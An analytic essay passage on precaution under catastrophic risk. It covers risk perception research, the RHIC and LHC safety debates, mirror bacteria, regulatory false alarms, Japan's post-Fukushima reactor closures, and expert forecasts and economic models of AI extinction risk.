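The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on how risky they seemed and on qualities such as how new, controllable or voluntary they were. Two groups of qualities explained much of the variation. One was *dread*, which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, fatal, involuntary, unfair or likely to kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or poorly understood by science. People generally saw the hazards they dreaded as riskier, and wanted them regulated more strictly. Experts' risk ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely than lay people's did.

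Several of the qualities that make up dread are also grounds for moral objection, so we can't conclude that the experts were rating risk and everyone else was rating fear. The stranger in the game of Russian roulette could complain that the danger is involuntary and unfair, whatever the odds. Ratings alone can't separate this objection from a belief that harm is likely, because the most dreaded hazards tend to have several of these qualities at once.

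A study by Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998), which Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe, compared people's reactions to radiation from nuclear waste with their reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that can collect in basements. Even when the risk and its consequences were identical, people reported a greater threat from nuclear waste and were more determined to reduce it. This difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater. A tenfold difference in risk significantly affected reactions to radon but not reactions to nuclear waste.

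Sunstein and Zeckhauser attribute this to outrage, which they think can make people neglect probability, as fear can. Yet people may have had good reason to be more determined about nuclear waste, since somebody else had created the danger. Their indifference to a tenfold change in probability may also be defensible, since people who reject any risk imposed without consent would find both probabilities unacceptable, but they should still prefer the smaller risk. If they thought nuclear waste was more likely to harm them when the stated odds were the same, they were either mistaken or didn't believe the figures.

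Johnson and colleagues (1993) found that people would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for flight insurance that covered every cause. This is a clearer example of error, because the broader policy also pays out after a terrorist attack, so no view about fairness or consent can explain the preference.

### Unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion could also be a mistake, if it comes from difficulty with probabilities that have more than one stage. A bet on drawing a red ball could take two forms. In one, a fair coin decides whether the ball comes from an urn with only red balls or one with only black balls, so the chance of red is one half. Economists call this a *compound risk*. In the other, the bettor doesn't know how many balls of each colour the urn contains.

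People who avoid both the coin version and the urn with unknown contents might be struggling with the arithmetic. But those who treat the coin version as an even bet and still avoid the urn have done the arithmetic and dislike not knowing what the urn contains.

Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested policymakers' attitudes to ambiguity at the 2015 climate conference in Paris. The blog post *Berger and Bosetti (2020) on Ambiguity Attitudes of Policymakers* (2022) reports a sample of 80 policymakers, plus 189 university students in a laboratory. The policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity. Their country of origin and skill with numbers affected their attitudes to compound risks but not to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti concluded that the aversion was not necessarily irrational and reflected a genuine preference about unknown probabilities.

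In *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, Berger and Bosetti (2016) found that most of their subjects, who again included students and policymakers, handled simple compound risks correctly but were not neutral towards ambiguity. This is better evidence of a preference than the shock experiment, because their experiment tested directly for the most obvious mistake.

In the Bocconi University article *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, Todesco nevertheless describes the same behaviour as a failure to act rationally. That would be right if everyone ought to maximise expected value, which is the point in dispute. Todesco also reports that the participants included researchers, journalists and business representatives as well as negotiators, so "policymakers" describes them only loosely.

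In ordinary life, people may also dislike unknown odds because they suspect that someone else knows more. A resident who cannot find out how safe a chemical plant is may assume that the company would have published a reassuring figure if it had one. Ambiguity aversion does not always favour precaution. A patient whose disease has a well-understood course might refuse a new treatment because its risks are unknown, even if it would probably help.

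### One large accident or many small ones

Many people assume that the public finds one disaster with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviews studies relevant to this assumption from psychology, economics and the decision sciences. It defines *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for a narrower range of possible losses when the expected loss is the same.

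Suppose that one policy will certainly lead to one death a year, while another carries a 1 per cent annual chance of an accident that kills 100 people. Each leads to one expected death a year. Someone averse to catastrophe prefers the first policy, even though it guarantees that somebody will die. Buchak's rule gives the same answer with the risk function *r*(*q*) = *q*². If each death counts as −1, the first policy is worth −1 and the second is worth

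−100 + 100 × 0.99² = −1.99.

Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. One possible explanation is that a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths in a given year leaves a 99 per cent chance that nobody will die, which many people would find attractive. People may also become less sensitive to each additional death as the number rises. If 100 deaths feel only ten times as bad as one, a 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths feels only a tenth as bad as one certain death.

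Unlike the first explanation, the second involves something close to an error, since the hundredth victim loses as much as the first victim. Some people might also think it fairer for everyone in a small community to face the same danger together than for one person to die while the rest benefit.

This is hard to reconcile with Slovic's finding that people dread hazards that could kill many at once. But those hazards are often also involuntary, unfamiliar and hard to control. To test whether people object to size itself, it is better to keep the expected number of deaths equal and change only how they are grouped. On present evidence, a regulator who gives extra weight to large accidents should not assume that most people want this.

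The review has less bearing on extinction, because a person who is indifferent between one accident with 100 deaths and 100 accidents with one death each might still think it far worse for everyone to die at once.

### When people learn more

Experiments usually record a quick answer, but defenders of the democratic reading often have in mind what citizens would want after hearing evidence and arguments. *The 'Better Argument' in Legitimate Risk Governance* argues that deliberation can reduce the influence of distorted perceptions. It also criticises, on practical and political grounds, proposals to let experts make "rational" decisions about risk for the public.

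Sunstein and Zeckhauser are less hopeful about discussion. They cite Alhakami and Slovic (1994) as evidence that talking about an unlikely danger makes people more worried, even when most of what they hear is apparently trustworthy reassurance. Talking may make the disaster easier to picture and therefore more frightening.

Britain's 2003 public debate on genetically modified crops, GM Nation?, included open meetings, which attracted many people who already had strong views. The organisers therefore also recruited small groups from the general public, who met twice and had time in between to find out more. By the second meeting, these groups were more willing to accept that genetic modification might bring some benefits, for instance in medicine and in developing countries. But their concerns had also grown stronger, and they were more convinced that nobody knew enough about the long-term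 effects. In the wider debate, there was little support for growing the crops commercially in the near future, and widespread distrust of government and large companies.

People who become more worried after learning more about a risk may have good reasons, such as discovering that the evidence is thinner than they thought or that they have little control over the companies involved. But vivid stories or a confident speaker could also have swayed them. Comparing their views before and after cannot show which explanation is right, or whether the reading or the conversation changed their minds.

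### How to tell an error from a value

Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that several habits of thought make the principle seem more useful than it is. One is *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. He thinks it leads people to guard against losses from a new technology while ignoring its benefits. Others are a belief that nature is benign, a focus on dangers that come to mind easily, and neglect of the harm regulation can do.

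Whether natural chemicals are safer than artificial ones is a question of fact, and people can be wrong about it, but minding a loss more than a missed gain may be a preference that people keep however much they learn. Not all mistakes lead people to want more precaution. Sunstein notes that heat waves receive little public attention while air travel causes a lot of concern, so people who judge by what comes to mind may want too little protection from the heat.

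One way to identify errors is to let people correct themselves. A researcher could ask someone how much they would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a shock and how much to avoid a 99 per cent chance, then show them both answers side by side and explain what they imply. If the person lowered their offer for the 1 per cent chance from $7 to 50 cents, the first answer was a mistake by their own standards. If they kept it at $7 because they hated the thought of waiting, the calculation had left out a harm.

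Testing whether people object to a lack of consent requires a different experiment. Researchers could describe a waste site to two groups, giving both the same probability of harm, checked by the same independent inspectors. One group would read that the residents had voted to accept the site, and the other that a company had built it without asking them. Both groups would then estimate how likely harm was and, separately, say how much they would do to stop the site. If the second group wanted stronger action but gave the same estimate, people would be objecting to the lack of consent. If its estimate was also higher, some of the difference in the action they wanted would come from anger affecting their judgement of the facts, or from distrust of the inspectors.

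Organisers of citizens' panels could randomly assign people to read balanced material alone, to read and discuss it, or to do neither. The material would need to cover the dangers of restricting the technology as well as those of using it. Organisers could ask everyone again some months later to see whether any change in their views lasted. If people came to agree on the probability of catastrophe but still disagreed about what to do, the dispute would probably be about values.

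The organisers would have no reliable probability of an unprecedented catastrophe to give participants. They could instead ask each person what they would choose if the chance were known to be zero, half a per cent or 1 per cent, and then if experts could say only that it lay between zero and 1 per cent. Someone who would go ahead at a known half a per cent but hold back when given the range may be averse to ambiguity, or may suspect that the true figure is near the top, so the organisers would have to ask for their reason.

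## Case histories: colliders, mirror bacteria, missed warnings and false alarms

In 1999 physicists had to assess a danger that nobody had ever observed and that would have affected everyone. Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A reader of *Scientific American* asked in a letter whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that colliders might produce strangelets. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", and that the press took up the story anyway.

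A strangelet would be a tiny lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If it were stable and negatively charged, it would attract nearby nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

### The physicists' case for safety

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they concluded in September 1999 that no delay was warranted. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a revised version of their findings, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to pose a danger, the collider to be able to make these lumps, and their charge to be negative. They thought each of these conditions unlikely.

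They also argued from cosmic rays, which are fast particles that travel through space. The Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between cosmic-ray iron nuclei and iron on its surface in five billion years, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.

The comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be almost at rest. Three physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, therefore looked at collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets made there would eventually fall into stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Since supernovae are rare, they calculated that the chance of catastrophe in ten years of running RHIC was below one in 50 million. But this limit doesn't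 hold if strangelets last long enough to do damage on Earth but decay before they reach a star. For this reason, Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory and treated the cosmic-ray limits as extra support.

Black holes became a more serious question when CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the reassurances changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC might make one. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has directly observed. A respected theorist questioned that prediction the next year, and CERN commissioned more work.

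The resulting *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate, but their safety argument no longer depended on it. If black holes were stable and electrically charged, those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, with no visible effect. If they were stable and neutral, they might pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Either the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years, or they would have had effects on those stars that astronomers could detect. The review concluded that the LHC presented "no conceivable danger".

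### How small is small enough?

The physicist Adrian Kent thought his colleagues had asked the wrong question about RHIC. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) set aside the theoretical arguments and considered only whether the limits from cosmic rays were reassuring on their own. A one-in-50-million chance of killing the world's six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from Jaffe and colleagues, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected loss is at least as bad.

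Some of the original reassurances were mistaken. The CERN team said it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. By their own estimate, each run could carry a risk of up to one in 50 million, so the expected number of catastrophes over that period could be as high as about one. The Brookhaven panel first said that an upper bound on the risk of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel withdrew the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

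Kent pointed out that these figures were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. This weakens the comparison with 120 certain deaths. Someone who saw a one-in-1,000 chance that the risk was as high as the limit, and otherwise thought it was zero, would expect 0.12 deaths. An analyst who maximises expected value should use that smaller figure. But reaching it means relying on the theoretical arguments, and the physicists had turned to cosmic rays partly so that the public wouldn't have to rely on those arguments.

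Kent also compared the limits with policy elsewhere. British guidelines on nuclear waste aimed to keep the yearly risk from some accidents below one in a million, even when an accident would probably kill fewer than ten people. Scaled up to the world's population, that standard would require a yearly risk of catastrophe well below 10⁻¹⁵ (one in a million billion). Counting future generations would lower it to about 10⁻²², though Kent accepted that this was controversial.

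Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry couldn't excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. He gave more weight to the objection that he had left out the benefits of research, since a discovery in physics might one day save many lives. He said those benefits might justify taking the risk but wouldn't make it negligible, which was what the laboratories had claimed.

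### The chance that the argument is wrong

A standard of 10⁻¹⁵ demands more certainty than almost any scientific argument can provide. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they calculate it on the assumption that their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

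P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(*X*) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A second, independent argument would help much more than greater precision in the original calculation, which would make almost no difference.

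A flaw rate of one in 1,000 may be too low. The three authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The CERN team's argument about supernovae has around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake overall. Experts have also made serious errors when they knew the stakes were high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 2007 a magnet unit for the LHC blew apart during a test. The director of the laboratory that built it admitted that four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

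The other figure, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends on it just as much. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total risk would be only about two in a billion. The danger that remains after an error depends on the kind of error, so the distinction Ord and colleagues draw between errors of theory, model and calculation is useful here too. A mistake in a calculation about supernovae has no effect on whether strangelets exist, and a catastrophe would still require all four of the conditions that Jaffe and colleagues described. A mistake in the underlying theory is more worrying, because it could undermine several reassurances at once.

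For the LHC, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. That judgement seems too strict, because the disaster would require several unlikely things to be true at once, whatever the flaw in the report. But 1,000 deaths is also a very high limit. If society would accept only one expected death, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.00015 per cent, which physicists would find much harder to defend.

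Critics worried that this reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because no proof of its safety is perfect. Ord and colleagues answered that, without a plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, the chance that dropping it causes a catastrophe and the chance that dropping it prevents one cancel out. They added that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, the overall estimate is about one in ten million.

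### Who decided about the colliders

Physicists and administrators largely decided how safe RHIC had to be. Kent understood that the US government had authorised it partly on the strength of the panel's first report, and he knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation after the panel revised that report. The first atomic bomb tests were a precedent for deciding this way. Scientists considered beforehand whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, reportedly told an interviewer later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been greater than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made up the figure and that it was far too large.

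CERN answers to a council in which each member state has one vote, so elected governments had some control over the LHC. But CERN's management commissioned the 2008 safety review, and four of its five authors worked at the laboratory. The lead author, John Ellis, later told *Physics World* that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson treats this as a sign that the research was aimed at a particular result. But Ellis added that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid, so he may have meant only that the cosmic-ray argument refutes each new speculation.

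In a talk at CERN in 2008, Ellis mentioned a poll in which most people thought the LHC was not worth the risk. On the democratic reading, this was a reason to do more than reassure the public, though the people polled might have answered differently after studying the cosmic-ray argument. *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions* (2007) recommends making decisions in stages and combining experts' assessments with people's preferences and values. For a collider, that might have meant running at low energy first while outsiders checked the argument. Kent suggested something similar for RHIC.

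Opponents of the LHC went to court instead. A Swiss court dismissed a claim because CERN has immunity under a treaty. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons. A plaintiff in Germany failed to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner, who had written the letter to *Scientific American*, and Luis Sancho demanded an environmental assessment under American law. Judge Helen Gillmor held that the United States was not involved enough in the LHC for the law to apply. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in the political process. When Johnson wrote in 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe.

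He doubts that the usual legal tests would have worked if one had. An American judge may temporarily stop an activity if there are "serious questions" about it and letting it continue would clearly cause more hardship than stopping it. The end of the world outweighs any delay to research, so the decision would depend on whether the questions are serious. A judge couldn't check the physics, and most of the expert witnesses would have a stake in the result. In a 1946 case about a mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway, an appeals court said that it "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would also stop the trains, because running them puts some lives at risk.

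Johnson's later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, proposes that judges examine the people who assessed the risk. Judges could ask whether the assessors had conflicts of interest, relied on untested theories, or worked at an institution that discouraged doubt. Judges are used to such questions, and the answers bear directly on how likely an argument is to be flawed, but much less on how likely a catastrophe would be if it were. Since about half the world's particle physicists use CERN, nearly every competent assessor would have some connection to it. A conflict of interest therefore seems a better reason to order an independent review than to ban the experiment.

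### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, biologists were much more cautious about a different danger. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins are made from left-handed amino acids, for example, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Nobody has made one, and doing so would probably take at least a decade.

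In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists (2024) argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support the work. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it either. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Several of the scientists had themselves been interested in making mirror cells.

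This is close to the Wingspread version of precaution, because the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to go ahead. It also resembles Pamuk's argument for restricting research before there is sufficient evidence of harm, although here the demand came from experts rather than a frightened public. The case for restraint was stronger than it was for colliders in two ways. First, cosmic rays have produced collisions similar to those in colliders for billions of years, but nature has apparently never produced a mirror bacterium whose effects anyone could study. Second, restraint meant giving up less, because no one had built an expensive machine and the group didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

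An expected-value calculation would probably give the same answer, since the benefits of a whole mirror bacterium look modest. Deciding where research should stop is harder. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, could help chemists produce those drugs cheaply, but it would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Neither the committee nor the scientists could force laboratories to comply, so they depended on researchers, funders and governments to agree.

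### Missed warnings

Regulators have much more experience with chemicals, drugs and diseases. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collected 14 case histories, including asbestos, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and overfishing. In most of them, someone gave a credible warning long before governments acted effectively. For example, a British factory inspector reported the harmful effects of asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type in general use until 1999.

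Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone subtitled their chapter on mad cow disease *How Reassurance Undermined Precaution*. British ministers spent years telling the public that beef was safe. In 1996 they acknowledged that it had probably caused a new, fatal brain disease in people, which went on to kill more than 170 in Britain. Uncertainty about the disease was real, but officials who had promised safety found it harder to take precautions that implied danger.

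These histories show that waiting for proof can lead to serious harm. We can't tell from them how often early warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which harm had occurred. Relying on these cases alone could lead someone to overestimate the value of precaution.

### Counting false alarms

Steffen Foss Hansen and two co-authors looked for the opposite mistake in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for cases between 1948 and 2004 that critics had described as regulation of a harmless or trivial risk, and found 88. They then checked whether each was really a false alarm, meaning that a government had regulated something as a hazard and later evidence had shown it wasn't one.

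Only four of the 88 cases passed: the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, the maize disease southern corn leaf blight, and the 1976 American swine flu campaign, in which the government vaccinated over 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In the other cases, the risk turned out to be real, scientists were still arguing about it, nobody had regulated it, or the critics were objecting to something else, such as a precaution that created a new risk.

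This is good evidence that critics have exaggerated the number of false alarms. But the 4 or 5 per cent figure can't be applied to precautions in general, because Hansen and his co-authors checked a list of complaints rather than a sample of regulations. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out cases where a government reduced a real risk at far too high a price, which is a common objection. And some false alarms may never come to light, because a manufacturer has less reason to pay for studies that might clear a chemical once a government has banned it.

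Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether regulators had been too cautious. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a harm of 20 if the warning is true. It is worth taking whenever the warning has more than a one in 20 chance of being true, so a sensible regulator could act on false warnings 18 times out of 20. If the precaution cost 15, acting on false warnings half the time would be too often.

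For *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), James Hammitt and colleagues compiled a list of nearly 3,000 risks and drew 100 at random rather than choosing famous cases. They then scored whether Europe or the United States had regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference. Europe became modestly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but the most common pattern was no change. Someone who knew only the disputes over hormones in beef and genetically modified crops would have expected a much larger gap.

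This study is the most trustworthy guide to how cautious the two were because it used random selection. But it compares their rules, not the results of those rules, so it can't show which protected people better. It also weights every risk it scores equally, regardless of how many people each one threatens.

### After Japan's reactors closed

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi measured one harm caused by precaution in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan's nuclear plants stopped operating and power companies burned more imported fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. The economists compared price changes and deaths across 21 large cities and found that when electricity cost more, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather.

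The economists estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied. Those cities contain only about 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure was probably higher. An earlier estimate attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima. The economists concluded that stopping nuclear power had killed more people than the accident.

The study is strong evidence that a precaution can cause deaths that nobody attributes to it. The effect of prices is hard to isolate, though, because the government was also urging people to save electricity, and some may have turned down their heating for that reason. The estimate also omits any deaths from the extra air pollution, and including them would increase the estimated harm from the closures.

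The deaths from closing the other reactors are better compared with the deaths the closures could be expected to prevent than with those from the evacuation. The closures couldn't bring back anyone who had already died. If another accident would have killed 10,000 people, the closures would have had to reduce its probability over those four years by about 13 percentage points to offset 1,280 deaths. That seems far too large a reduction to expect for reactors in general, but perhaps not for a few old ones on dangerous sites. Japan could also have kept the reactors closed and paid for poorer households to heat their homes, so some of the deaths resulted from how the government carried out the precaution.

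### Catastrophes that leave no record

Nobody would survive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so no collection of past cases can include one. A record without disasters is also weak evidence about rare events. A technology with the 0.1 per cent yearly risk of ruin considered earlier would still have about a 90 per cent chance of running for a century without disaster.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed in 2005 that the same problem affected part of the case for RHIC. The Earth's survival can't show that such disasters are rare, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Bostrom and Tegmark instead used the date of the Earth's formation. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that the risk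 from colliders was below one in a trillion a year, which is more reassuring than the original limit. But as Ord and colleagues point out, RHIC had by then been running for five years on the basis of a flawed argument.

Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. If ten of the 3,000 risks on Hammitt's list could have ended civilisation, a random sample of 100 would have about a 70 per cent chance of including none of them.

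Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate on smaller disasters of the same type, where these exist. If a laboratory's safety model predicts one minor leak of a pathogen every 50 years and three occur in ten years, nobody should trust its estimate of the risk of a pandemic. This test can't be applied to a black hole that destroys the Earth or to a mirror bacterium, because neither has a common, minor version.

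## Advanced AI: forecasts, economic models and risk thresholds

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so they have to ask people for estimates. These vary enormously, but typical ones are far higher than the one-in-a-million risks that trouble decision theorists.

### Is the probability small?

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. The median estimates were:

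| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lowest of these figures is a 0.08 per cent chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of people. Ten per cent of eight billion is 800 million, so even this chance amounts to at least 640,000 expected deaths. No plausible de minimis threshold would exclude this risk, and the expected loss is large even without counting people not yet born.

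Other people give much higher figures, often for a worse outcome. *The Problem* (2024), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, calls human extinction the "expected outcome" if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. He once suggested a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and in 2024 he put the existential threat above 50 per cent. In an older survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording.

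Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI researchers had publicly acknowledged a "non-zero" chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. That is less useful than a more precise estimate, because someone who thought the chance was one in a billion could agree with it. One of the researchers, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, went further and wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous.

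A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all their questions came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a tenth puts it at 50 per cent. The median is 0.1 per cent, but the average is about 5 per cent. An analyst who trusts all ten equally should use the average, so the decision depends heavily on whether the tenth expert deserves as much trust as the others.

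The estimates may also change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The experts thought catastrophe about five times as likely in a world of rapid progress, though a larger impact isn't necessarily more harmful.

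If these estimates are even roughly right, ordinary expected-value reasoning already requires a lot of caution, and the puzzles about Pascal's wager hardly matter. A sceptic could reply that nobody has shown that experts can forecast an unprecedented catastrophe, and their numbers are little more than guesses. The dispute is then about the knowledge condition, specifically whether a theoretical argument and a set of guesses are enough to justify precaution. The judges in *Pfizer* would have wanted scientific support for the mechanism, which is easier to provide for AI that helps someone make a biological weapon than for AI that escapes human control.

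But rejecting the experts' numbers doesn't make the probability zero. One mistake listed in the July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. A sceptic who thinks the experts' estimate is ten times too high would still put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 0.5 per cent if progress is rapid.

### How much risk is growth worth?

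A probability of a few per cent might be worth accepting if the benefits were large enough. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to work out how large they would have to be in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that he published in a journal the following year. He imagines that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* but carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone.

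To compare these, he needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c*, and *u′*(*c*) is the utility of one more unit, this value is

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u′*(*c*) × *c*).

American figures put a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is currently about 6. Another year of AI has an expected cost of *δ* × *v* and a benefit of *g*. It is therefore worth continuing as long as

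*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*/*δ*.

Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below the starting *v* of 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all. If the risk is 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 10, and they should use it until they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If *γ* is 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10 and people should stop. They would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption set at 1. In that case *v* reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years and carries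 a total extinction risk of 4 per cent. People who are already comfortable gain less from the next rise in income and have more to lose by dying.

Jones calls his two values of *δ* "completely made up", so in a second model he instead calculates the highest risk of extinction from AI that would be worth taking. This risk arises only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people would die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may also halve.

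| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If *γ* is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because there is a limit to how good consumption can make a year of life. But a second century of life may be worth nearly as much as the first, so the prospect of medical advances that lengthen life raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter.

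The experts' estimate of 5 per cent by 2050 under rapid progress is close to Jones's cut-off of 4.9 per cent, but his figure is for a catastrophe that kills everyone, while most people could survive the one in the experts' estimate. Jones's model may also overstate the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave only a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would be growing by 10 per cent or more in 2050, even if AI progress was rapid. If AI raised growth to only 4 per cent, and *γ* was 2, Jones's formula would give a cut-off of 2.5 per cent.

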